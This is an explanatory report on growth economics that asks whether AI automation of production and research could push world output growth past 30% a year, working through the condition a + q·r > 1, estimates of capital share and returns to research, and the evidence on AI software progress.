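# Capital share, returns to scale and explosive growth from AI automation

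## How growth models describe capital, labor and ideas

Growth economics studies why an economy's output rises and what sets the pace. One open question is whether artificial intelligence could change that pace. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) points out that output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and a century of tractors, assembly lines and computers did not raise that rate. Some economists nonetheless think that AI able to do most human work could raise the growth of world output above 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses 30% as the threshold for "explosive growth". An economy growing at that rate doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

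A labor-saving machine normally raises a country's income once, but machines that replace workers might also change its growth rate. Under the proposed explanation, growth is normally limited because a richer economy can buy more machines but not more workers. As workers become scarce relative to machines, each round of investment adds less output than the one before. If the machines can themselves serve as workers, this limit may disappear.

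### Why capital alone runs out of steam

Economists describe production with an equation that gives output for any combination of inputs. The most common version, the Cobb-Douglas production function, is

Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labor and A is the level of technology. Statisticians estimate A as total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets per unit of combined inputs. The exponent a is the percentage rise in output from 1% more capital. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, a also equals the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital. The labor share is the rest of national income.

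If a is 0.4 and capital doubles while labor and technology stay fixed, output is multiplied by 2^0.4, an increase of about 32%. If the economy saves a constant fraction of its output, saving also rises by 32%, but twice as many machines now wear out each year. If saving only just covered wear and tear before the doubling, it can't maintain the larger stock, and capital shrinks back to its original level.

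An invention sets off a loop that fades in the same way. Suppose it raises output by 1%. The extra output eventually funds 1% more capital, which adds 0.4% to output. That funds another 0.4% of capital, which adds 0.16%. The rounds sum to about 1.7%, and then growth stops. Davidson illustrates this with laptops. The first ones make people more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use another. Robert Solow built this result into the standard growth model in 1956. In his model, the only lasting source of higher income per person is technological progress, which the model does not explain.

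### Inputs that output can buy

Davidson calls an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people invest part of what they produce, but human labor in rich countries is not, because higher incomes there don't lead to more births. The letter a can therefore stand more generally for the accumulable share in production, which is the percentage rise in output from 1% more of every accumulable input, with technology held fixed. Today the accumulable share is roughly the capital share.

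AI would blur the line between capital and labor. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats "artificial labour" as a third input beside capital and human labor. It performs tasks that would otherwise need people, but investors can build, own and accumulate it like machines. Each kind of work that artificial labor takes over shifts weight from labor's exponent to capital's exponent, a.

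The usual benchmark for how high a could go comes from the replication argument, which Jones (2019) explains in *Paul Romer* with a computer factory. A company can double its output of computers by building an identical factory and filling it with identical workers and materials. Doubling all the physical inputs doubles output. This property, called constant returns to scale, is why the exponents on capital and labor sum to 1. If output could buy everything in the second factory, including the staff, a would reach 1 and the loop from output to capital and back would no longer fade.

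Land complicates this, because the second factory needs a second site. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts natural resources' share of income below 5%, so on that figure full automation would raise *a* to about 0.95.

### Ideas, and why they get harder to find

Paul Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize for the insight that an idea, such as the design of a computer, doesn't have to be invented again for each new factory that uses it. A machine or an hour of a surgeon's time is rival, meaning that one person's use of it keeps others from using it. A design or a formula is nonrival, so any number of factories can use it at once. Doubling the physical inputs doubles output, so doubling the stock of useful ideas as well must more than double it. In the equation above, doubling capital, labor and technology quadruples output. Jones connects this to incomes by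 noting that one more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet could make every office worker more productive.

Ideas, too, need inputs. In words, the growth rate of technology rises with research effort and falls as technology advances. Jones writes the relation as

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

where R is research effort. The exponent λ allows for duplication, since two teams chasing the same result may achieve less than twice as much as one. The exponent β measures how fast further percentage gains become harder. For technology to keep growing at a constant rate, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so the growth rate of technology settles at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. That ratio is the returns to research, r: the long-run percentage rise in technology from a sustained 1% rise in effort. Take r = 1/3, close to a common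 estimate for the US economy. Research effort that grows by 3% a year then yields 1% a year of technological progress. If effort stops growing, discoveries continue, but the growth rate drifts down toward zero.

When economists say that ideas get harder to find, they mean that β is positive. The clearest example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chip density grew at a steady 35% a year from the early 1970s, but by the end of the period Jones describes, each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start.

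In semi-endogenous growth models, research drives progress, but progress lasts only if research effort keeps growing. As long as researchers are human, that ultimately requires a growing population. Other sources can sustain growth for a long time. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about a fifth of US growth since 1950, and that most of the rest came from more schooling, a better allocation of people and resources, and a rising share of people in research. None of these gains can continue forever.

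Research also uses inputs that money can buy, such as laboratory equipment and computing time. The accumulable share in research, q, measures how strongly research effort depends on these inputs. With q = 0.3, 10% more of every purchasable input raises research effort by about 3%. AI systems that do the work of researchers would push q toward 1, and higher output would then speed up invention as well as investment. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) separates this economic feedback loop from a technological one, in which advances in one research field help the others. In the paper's model, growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

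### How well machines stand in for people

The Cobb-Douglas equation contains a hidden assumption about how easily capital replaces labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, brings it into the open. It is the percentage by which firms shift the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. Cobb-Douglas fixes σ at 1. A more general equation, with equal weights on the two inputs, allows any value:

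Y = [½ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Start with one unit each of capital and labor, which make one unit of output, then add capital while labor stays at one. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas equation with a = 0.5.)

| σ | Output with 100 units of capital | Output with 10,000 units | Capital share with 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
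| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | 91% |

At σ = 0.5, adding machines can never more than double output, while at σ = 2 output grows without limit, eventually almost in proportion to capital. The share a, in the last column, stays constant only when σ equals 1. As capital accumulates, a falls toward zero if σ is below 1 and rises toward 1 if σ is above 1. Trammell and Korinek judge that σ between capital and labor is no higher than 1 today, and their central question is whether AI will raise it above 1.

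Davidson illustrates the low case with a cheese sandwich. If machines bake the bread and make the cheese but a person still assembles the sandwiches, production can go only as fast as that person works. An essential task that improves slowly is called a weak link.

Since the 1990s, economists have also developed a finer-grained way to model automation. They treat production as a large set of tasks and define the automated share, f, as the fraction of labor's tasks that machines now perform. A machine can fully replace a worker within an automated task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, stays below 1 because an economy needs some of each task's output.

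In Trammell and Korinek's version, automation helps mainly by concentrating workers on the remaining tasks. Suppose f, the share of tasks automated, rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The same workforce now covers half as many tasks, with twice as many people on each. If machines are plentiful and the tasks have to come in fixed proportions, output doubles. So an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks every year can grow at a constant rate for a very long time, which may partly explain why growth has stayed so steady through a century of automation. The result is different at f = 1, where no task requires a person and capital can expand production without labor.

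New tasks keep appearing, so full automation may be further off than a list of today's jobs implies. Trammell and Korinek reply that human abilities are finite, and machines that matched all of them could do the new tasks too.

### A higher level, a faster rate, a rising rate

Claims that AI will "boost growth" can mean different things, because a permanent gain in the level of output may raise the growth rate only temporarily. Suppose AI automates a fixed batch of tasks over ten years and leaves output 20% higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth is almost two percentage points above its old rate during that decade and then returns to it, while output stays 20% higher.

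Growth can also settle at a faster, steady rate. With labor fixed and technology improving at a constant pace, long-run growth equals that pace divided by 1 − a. If technology improves by 1% a year and a is one third, output grows by 1.5% a year. If a rises to 0.95, the full-automation case with land as the only fixed input, output grows by 20% a year with the same improvement in technology. This example, from Trammell and Korinek, shows that small changes in a have a large effect on growth when a is close to 1.

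Super-exponential growth means that the yearly growth rate keeps rising. If a reaches 1 and technology still improves, each generation of machines builds the next one faster. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the robots double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. In some models output reaches infinity at a finite date, though nobody takes that literally. Davidson argues that the equations will stop applying once the economy runs into physical limits, which still leaves room for explosive growth before then.

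Explosive growth is defined by its speed and super-exponential growth by its acceleration, so either can occur without the other. Steady growth of 35% a year would be explosive but not super-exponential. If growth rose from 0.03% to 0.3% a year over several millennia, it would be super-exponential, but nobody living through it would notice. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) refines the 30% threshold by requiring world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

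### Has the loop run before?

Davidson argues that this feedback loop has operated before, with people in the place of robots. For most of history, more output meant more food, and more food meant more surviving children, so population could accumulate as output rose. More people had more ideas, which raised output and sped up growth. On the estimates he uses, growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

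The loop broke around 1880 with the demographic transition, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Higher output then raised incomes rather than population. Income per person at the technological frontier has grown at a roughly constant rate since about 1900. On this account, AI workers would restore the loop because higher output could again add labor. Davidson considers whether ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century, but concludes from several growth models that growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept rising with output.

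The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for the mechanism by comparing five regions that had been cut off from one another for about 10,000 years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as they had by initial population. But five regions are too few for a strong test, and Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

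The rival view is that growth rose in a single step, spread over the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, with no long acceleration before it. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found most of the premodern data nearly worthless for settling the question. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE, for example, appear to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel concluded that a single transition fits the remaining data at least as well as a long acceleration does. Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but replied that growth kept accelerating after 1500, the only period with decent data.

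Better evidence now exists for England. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates English productivity from wages and population. Wages rose sharply after the Black Death and later plagues halved the population, then fell as the population recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which implies no measurable productivity growth between those dates. Productivity grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The long period without growth fits the step view better than the smooth one, but the evidence is not decisive, because the very slow growth that Kremer's figures imply for 1200 to 1500 lies within the study's margin of error and because England borrowed ideas from elsewhere.

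David Roodman, who built the best-known statistical model of smooth acceleration, concedes in his reply to Garfinkel that growth may accelerate in episodes. When fitted to data up to 1700, his model gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output being as high as it was in 1820. He adds that a history of episodes does not rule out another one. The argument about AI does not depend entirely on this dispute. Erdil and Besiroglu find the feedback from output to AI labor persuasive even if it explains the past poorly, because it follows from how production and research respond to their inputs, regardless of what started growth.

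## The condition for accelerating growth

When output feeds back into inputs, growth accelerates only if each round adds more than the one before. This feedback runs through both investment and research, so the condition depends on the sum of the two effects.

Production can be written as Y = A · X^a, where X is everything that output can buy (machines, buildings, AI systems), while human labor and land stay fixed. Suppose output rises permanently by 1% and people keep investing the same fraction of it.

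1. Investment rises by 1%, and in time so does X.
2. In production, 1% more X adds a% to output.
3. In research, 1% more X raises research effort by q%.
4. Each extra 1% of research effort eventually raises technology by r%, so technology, and output with it, rises by q·r%.

The original 1% comes back as (a + q·r)%. If that sum is below 1, the rounds shrink and add up to a finite gain. If it is above 1, each round is larger than the last. Growth therefore accelerates when

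a + q·r > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu reach the same condition for the case q = 1. They assume that a constant fraction of output goes to research, so research spending rises in step with output. They write the condition as β + λ/φ > 1, where their β is a and their λ/φ is r in this report's notation. To prove it, they split output growth into growth in technology and growth in inputs, then show that the growth rate is at least proportional to output raised to the power (a + r − 1)/(a + 1/β). In this expression, β has this report's meaning, which is how fast ideas get harder to find. The power is positive only if a + r exceeds 1, in which case a larger economy grows faster.

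Davidson's version of the condition, in which people still do part of the research, is ηβ/(1 − α) > 1 − φ. The exponents on capital in production and in research are α and β, η is the effect of technology on output, and φ is lower when ideas get harder to find more quickly. With η = 1, β/(1 − φ) equals q·r, and the inequality rearranges to a + q·r > 1.

The condition also applies to a feedback loop within AI research alone. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) describes a model of this loop by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which AI labor equals computing power times the efficiency of AI software, and AI does all the research on that software. Here AI labor is the output. If computing power is fixed, a is 0, and because AI does all the research, q is 1. The condition becomes r > 1, where r now measures the returns to software research instead of research in the whole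 economy.

### Worked cases

Erdil and Besiroglu use r = 0.32, an estimate for the US economy. With that value, the condition gives the following results.

| Case | a | q | a + q·r | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's economy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.43 | No |
| Only research automated | 0.4 | 1 | 0.72 | No |
| Only production automated | 1 | 0.1 | 1.03 | Barely |
| Both automated | 1 | 1 | 1.32 | Yes |
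| Both automated, fixed factor with a 10% share of production | 0.9 | 1 | 1.22 | Yes |
| Both automated, fixed factor with a 35% share of production | 0.65 | 1 | 0.97 | No |

In today's economy, the research loop has little effect. An invention that initially raises output by 1% eventually raises it by 1.76% with both loops, compared with 1.67% with the investment loop alone.

Automating production does more than automating research, because a counts in full while q is multiplied by 0.32. Using a wider set of models, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

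With research fully automated, a has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. If machines took over production and research at the same pace, so that a and q stayed equal, both would have to exceed about 0.76. Davidson's figure is 0.75 because he rounds r up to one third. He thought capital's share was unlikely to reach that level within a couple of decades on current trends, but that it was possible by 2100.

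### Land and other fixed factors

If everything else were automated, growth would accelerate unless land and natural resources received at least 32% of income. Their share today is less than 5%. Land's share used to be much higher. Davidson notes that the economist Michael Kremer took one third as a high estimate, based on contracts between landlords and sharecroppers. An economy that dependent on land would be almost exactly at the threshold, even with fully automated research.

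Falling just short of the threshold is also very different from falling far short of it. At 0.97, a one-time 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 33%, although the later rounds take a long time to arrive.

The harder problem is that land's share may not stay at 5%. If machines are a poor substitute for land, land becomes the bottleneck as machines multiply. Trammell and Korinek point out that land's share of income would then rise toward 1, and *a* would fall toward 0. They don't expect this soon, since people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu add that only about 1.5 million of Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land are built up.

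These limits leave room for a burst of explosive growth, but not for a century of it. If the economy grew 30% a year with no gains in efficiency, built-up land would cover the whole habitable area in about 16 years, and energy use would match the sunlight in about 33.

### Direction and speed

The condition shows whether growth speeds up, but not how fast it is or how soon it becomes explosive. Suppose output follows

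dY/dt = k · Y^1.25

This is close to the case with both sectors automated. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives an exponent of about 1.24 in that case, if doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery.

The growth rate in this equation is k · Y^0.25, so a tenfold increase in the growth rate requires a 10,000-fold increase in output. An economy growing at 3% a year takes 120 years to reach 30%, while one growing at 20% takes under seven years, because its output has to grow only fivefold. Both economies satisfy the condition for accelerating growth, so the condition alone doesn't determine whether explosive growth would arrive within a lifetime.

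The initial growth rate depends on how much it costs to build the machines that do workers' jobs. In the simplest case, a = 1 and there is no technological progress. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, and growth equals the saving rate times the output per dollar of machines, minus the share of machines that wears out each year. None of these numbers changes as the economy expands, so growth is steady.

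Growth can still be fast. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $15,000, assuming that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, an economy that saved 20% of its output would grow by about 30% a year. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is near the high end of the estimates they cite, their formula gives only 6%.

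The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and assumes negligible wear and tear. If 30% of the machines wore out each year, the economy would have to save 40% of its output to grow at 30%. Computing prices, however, were halving about every two and a half years. Growth could therefore be explosive without accelerating if AI labor is cheap. If AI labor is expensive, growth could accelerate for decades before anyone notices.

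### Why the accumulable share moves

The worked cases treat a as a constant, but unless σ equals 1, a moves toward 1 or 0 as capital accumulates. The same applies to q in research. The long-run outcome therefore depends on the values that a and q approach.

Davidson works through the four combinations. If σ is below 1 in both sectors, a and q both fall toward 0 and growth does not accelerate. If σ is above 1 in both, the sum tends to 1 + r. If σ is above 1 only in production, a tends to 1, and any lasting technological progress is enough to make growth accelerate. If σ is above 1 only in research, the sum tends to r, so r would have to exceed 1, about three times its US estimate, for growth to accelerate. In that case, human work in production would still hold back growth even if AI did all the research.

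Automation has the opposite effect, raising capital's share of income by moving tasks from labor to capital. For example, machines might do half the tasks and capital earn half of income in an economy with σ = 0.5. If capital then grows 100-fold and nothing else changes, its share falls to 1%. If machines' share of tasks also rises to 91%, capital's share of income returns to 50%. Davidson puts capital's share at around 30% for most of the half-century before his report, with a recent rise to about 40%. It may have changed so little while automation continued because capital accumulation and automation roughly offset each other.

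This weakens any forecast based on a threshold for the capital share. The share can stay steady during rapid automation, and it could jump when machines take over the last tasks. Davidson therefore puts limited weight on the 0.75 threshold and more on how quickly AI automates tasks. He thinks explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, research and putting new technologies to use.

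### When a tenth of the tasks remain

If automation stops while people still do a tenth of all tasks, growth can't accelerate forever, but output might make a very large one-time jump. Two formulas give very different estimates of the jump's size.

Suppose a share f = 0.9 of tasks is automated and those tasks become free, so the economy can perform unlimited amounts of them. With σ = 0.5, output is 1 divided by the average of 1/x over all tasks, where x is the amount of each task performed. If x is initially 1 for every task, automation reduces 1/x to zero for nine tenths of them, the average falls from 1 to 0.1, and output rises tenfold. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use this formula in their work on weak links.

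Erdil and Besiroglu get 100-fold, because they also move the freed inputs. Nine tenths of the people and equipment no longer have anything to do. If all of them switch to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as much input, and output rises by another factor of ten. The general formulas are

- without moving inputs: (1/(1 − f))^(σ/(1−σ))
- with moving inputs: (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

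| σ | Gain without moving inputs | Gain with moving inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |

The ratio between the formulas is 1/(1 − f), here 10, for any value of σ. They differ only in whether they assume that people whose work AI takes over can do the work that is left. A truck driver can't become a surgeon in a year, and Davidson calls frictionless reallocation unrealistic. Much more reallocation is possible over a generation, with retraining and new entrants. The smaller gain is therefore a better guide to the first years, and the larger one is a ceiling for later.

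A one-time gain can also support explosive growth for only a limited time. At 30% growth a year, a 2.7-fold gain is used up in under four years, a tenfold gain in about nine and a 100-fold gain in about 18. If the gains arrive more slowly, growth may never reach 30%. For example, a 10,000-fold increase spread evenly over 80 years amounts to growth of about 12% a year.

If tasks are automated at a steady rate, output is unlikely to grow at an even pace, because the last tasks to be automated limit total output. With σ = 0.5 and inputs that can move freely between tasks, automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by 23%, while going from 80% to 90% automated quadruples it.

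The assumption that AI's input can be scaled up freely is also strong. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if AI never supplied more than nine times the existing input to any task, output could rise at most tenfold, even if every task were automated. They estimate that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

### What the 2021 and 2023 reports concluded

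Davidson's main conclusion was that the probability of explosive growth this century is above 10%. He got this figure by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that it then causes explosive growth.

His best guess, in an appendix, was about 30%. He gave a 45% chance that by 2080 AI could do any job that a top human worker can do remotely. Given AI that could replace workers, he put an 80% chance on a strong tendency toward explosive growth and a 75% chance on no unforeseen bottleneck preventing it, for a combined 60%. He added that on another day his overall figure might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%. He thought it more likely, at about 40%, that growth would slow over the century.

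Davidson's 30% is not conditional on advanced AI arriving, although Erdil and Besiroglu later cited it as if it were. They judged explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all human work, which on their scale means 33% to 66%, and called probabilities below 20% unreasonably low. Davidson's comparable figure is 60%.

The two reports therefore nearly agree on what advanced AI would do. Economists in general did not share this view. In a 2018 survey that Davidson cites, every respondent was at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than about 6% a year on average until 2100. The survey's questions did not mention AI or cover extreme outcomes, so the answers don't show what those economists would say about the condition.

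Erdil and Besiroglu also gave regulation, fixed inputs, slow automation and unreliable AI systems a 10% to 33% chance each of preventing explosive growth. They gave physical limits and a preference for human-made services a 1% to 10% chance each. These chances can't be combined as if they were independent, because a low σ would make several of the obstacles worse at once.

### Objections to the models

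One objection is that these models eventually predict infinite output, which is impossible. With an exponent of 1.25 and a starting growth rate of 3%, this happens after 133 years. Robert Solow mocked theories in which a quantity will exceed "any stated bound before Christmas". Ord agrees with Davidson that the equations would stop applying before output became infinite, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of a population only until it runs out of room.

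Ord also shows that the growth rate can rise without limit while output stays finite at every date. This happens if dY/dt is proportional to Y · log(Y) instead of a power of Y. Output could become infinite only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop shrank toward zero. Factories and power plants take time to build, so infinite output is the least believable part of these models, but the case for explosive growth doesn't depend on it.

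Another objection is that the whole framework may be wrong, because incomes in rich countries have grown steadily for 150 years. If growth came only from inputs that output can buy, it would be steady only when a + q·r equals exactly 1, and any other value would make it explode or fade. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, and Solow compared relying on such a coincidence to believing in the tooth fairy.

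Davidson answers that semi-endogenous models don't need the coincidence. With the sum anywhere below 1, output grows steadily if the number of workers and researchers does. With today's values, 1% more people each year gives about 1.6% more output. The coincidence is a problem for theories in which growth sustains itself without more people. Davidson still gives a roughly 25% chance that some unknown mechanism will keep incomes growing at 2% a year even as population growth slows.

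The most serious objection is that nobody has observed a modern economy in which the sum exceeds 1. The estimates of a, q and r come from economies where the sum is near 0.43, but the models apply them to one where it is 1.32. Davidson concedes that the lack of a recent precedent is a reason to doubt the prediction. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it a reason to avoid high confidence in either direction.

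The equations also leave out politics. Benjamin Jones, an economist who commented on Davidson's report, suggested that regulation might limit the effects of AI on growth. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out, and the government had abandoned the bans by the 1840s. But other countries wanted that technology, so the example is weak evidence about what would happen if most governments chose to restrict AI.

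Forecasts of steady growth also depend on an untested assumption. Davidson examined statistical models that use data since 1900 to project income to 2100. These models assume a constant long-run growth rate, so they place explosive growth more than 25 standard deviations from their central forecast. This near-certainty comes from the assumption, because data from a century without AI workers can't show how such workers would affect growth.

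## What measurement says about each parameter

Economists have estimated every quantity in the condition a + q·r > 1, but only in economies where people still do most of the work. Some of those estimates would probably hold in an automated economy, but others depend on conditions that automation would end.

### Capital share

Capital's share of income in US private businesses was 42% in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That figure is partly an estimate, because statisticians have to divide the earnings of the self-employed between labor and capital. A self-employed plumber's income, for example, pays for both her work and her van.

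Even a perfectly measured capital share equals *a* only if firms earn no profit above the cost of their inputs. Suppose wages take 58% of income, the cost of capital 32% and pure profit 10%. The measured capital share would be 42%, but capital accounts for only 32 of the 90 points of cost, so with constant returns to scale, *a* would be about 0.36. Capital income also includes rent on land, which can't be increased by investing output. Profit and land rent both make the measured capital share higher than *a*.

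The capital share can be low even after a lot of automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026) compared the two for US private business in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

| Year | Automated share of tasks (f) | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 42% |

Machines took over most of the remaining tasks, but capital's share of income rose by only seven percentage points. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation raised capital's share, but better machines lowered it by nearly as much.

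The same data yield an estimate of how much automation contributed to growth. In the model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes exactly as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first, and the gain comes later as the machine improves. Labor's productivity, adjusted for its share of income, grew by 2.3% a year from 1950 to 2023. Each year, firms automated 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. With σ = 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks raises their productivity by 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year, which explains all of the growth. People therefore hardly improved at individual tasks, and machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had kept the 1950 division of tasks, TFP growth would have been at least 87% lower.

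The weak point is the measurement of f, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry, all of which people could in principle do. They then asked how far machines had taken over each task in each decade, and averaged the answers with equal weights. They plan to repeat the exercise to get margins of error.

If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, concentrating workers explains only 1.2 points of the 2.3% growth in labor's productivity. The minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and almost all the growth that the method can attribute to automation disappears. The contrast in the table is less sensitive to the speed of automation, since f would still have risen from 33% to about 64% at half the rate.

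Today's capital share is therefore a poor guide to the value of a after full automation. In the computer industry, machines do more than 85% of tasks by the same measure, yet capital earned only 46% of income in 2017.

### Returns to scale

At a = 0.68, the threshold for an economy with fully automated research, doubling every input that output can buy would raise output by only 60%.

Estimates for firms and industries are much higher. Basu and Fernald (1997), in *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production*, compared growth in industries' output with growth in their combined inputs. They found constant or slightly decreasing returns in a typical industry, so doubling the inputs would roughly double output. Erdil and Besiroglu cite this paper and a study of British firms by Kariel and Savagar (2022) as evidence that returns to scale are far above 0.68.

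Neither kind of estimate establishes returns to scale for the world economy. A firm that doubles in size can buy land and electricity from others, but the world as a whole can't. Firm data also miss benefits that spread between firms, such as a larger pool of suppliers. Basu and Fernald got higher estimates for larger groups of industries, partly because activity shifted between industries with different returns. The replication argument remains the main reason to expect constant returns when every physical input doubles, but how soon the inputs that can't double would start to limit output is an open question.

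Land and energy leave considerable room for growth. Earth has more than 60 times as much habitable land as built-up land. Erdil and Besiroglu compare human energy use of 4 × 10^13 watts with 4.4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight, a factor of about 1,100. Trammell and Korinek's figures imply a factor of more than 5,000. This roughly fivefold difference matters less than it seems to, because an economy growing at 30% a year would grow that much in just over six years.

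These are upper limits on physical quantities, and they don't measure a. Land could become expensive long before all of it was built on. More efficient use of land and energy would counteract this.

Machines also take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, where output grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in the best years. Explosive growth would require twice that peak rate worldwide, though AI would help build the factories. They also made a cruder estimate from history. Growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 since the agricultural era, and one major new bottleneck has appeared in that time, when population growth stopped keeping pace with output. A simple statistical rule applied to that record gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold. They settled on a much lower probability because measured returns to scale are well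 above 0.68, and because a fast-growing stock of AI workers could make growth explosive for a time even if a bottleneck appeared later. The 40% figure also rests on a single past bottleneck, which is very little data.

### Returns to research in the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much more research each new advance requires. It measured research effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. For the US economy, each 1% rise in TFP increased the effort needed for the next 1% gain by about 3.1%. If doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery, r is 1/3.1, or about 0.32.

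The same method gives about 5 for computer chips. Research effort rose 18-fold in a little over four decades, or about 7% a year, while chip density grew 35% a year, five times as fast.

Adding the two numbers would count chips twice, because TFP for the whole economy already includes the benefits of better chips. The units also differ, since doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't double output. Jones and Tonetti report that computers account for only about 3% of income in private business, so a 5% improvement in chips raises output by roughly 0.15%.

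The figure of 0.32 is based on only one country's history and is calculated as if research caused all TFP growth, although some of that growth came from better allocation of people and resources. Without that part, r would be lower. US firms also use foreign discoveries, so domestic spending is an imperfect measure of the research behind US growth.

### Returns to research in AI software

For AI systems that do all AI research on a fixed stock of computers, the threshold is r > 1. Most central estimates of r for AI software are close to 1.

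*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tested several statistical methods on cases that included software, and its software estimates center on about 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) got higher values, but warns that the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are shakier than most people realize. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research.

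*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple calculation for r. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, where efficiency means how little computing power a model needs to reach a given level of ability. The paper takes efficiency to triple every year. Staff and computing power for experiments also roughly triple, so r is about 1. The paper's survey of the evidence includes several other rates of progress, which imply very different values of r for the same growth in inputs.

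| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, Cunningham and colleagues' choice | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All software improvements, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All software improvements, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The newest estimate has the same problem. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress. The first lets AI do its existing research tasks with less computing power. Tadepalli estimates its return, the closest match to r, at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). The second lets AI take over tasks that only people could do before. He estimates its return at 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22) by combining the length of tasks that AI can complete with data on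 how long people need for research tasks. In his model, both returns must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Uncertainty about the speed of efficiency gains affects the result more than all his other inputs combined.

These studies are not independent. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a widely cited 2025 analysis, draws heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. Agreement between such papers is weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent studies.

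Part of the measured progress may also depend on larger computers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of it to methods that save far more computing power in large models than in small ones. The measured rate then depends on the older method chosen for comparison, and a very old one can exaggerate recent progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the gains. An r estimated while computing power grew fourfold or fivefold a year could therefore be too high for a world where computing power stays constant. But Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to have large computers, and that with fixed hardware they might look for different methods.

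The measure of research inputs is no better, because AI companies don't publish how much of their research budget goes to running AI systems that do research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The simple ratio works only when progress is steady, so a change this fast makes it hard to update r with recent data.

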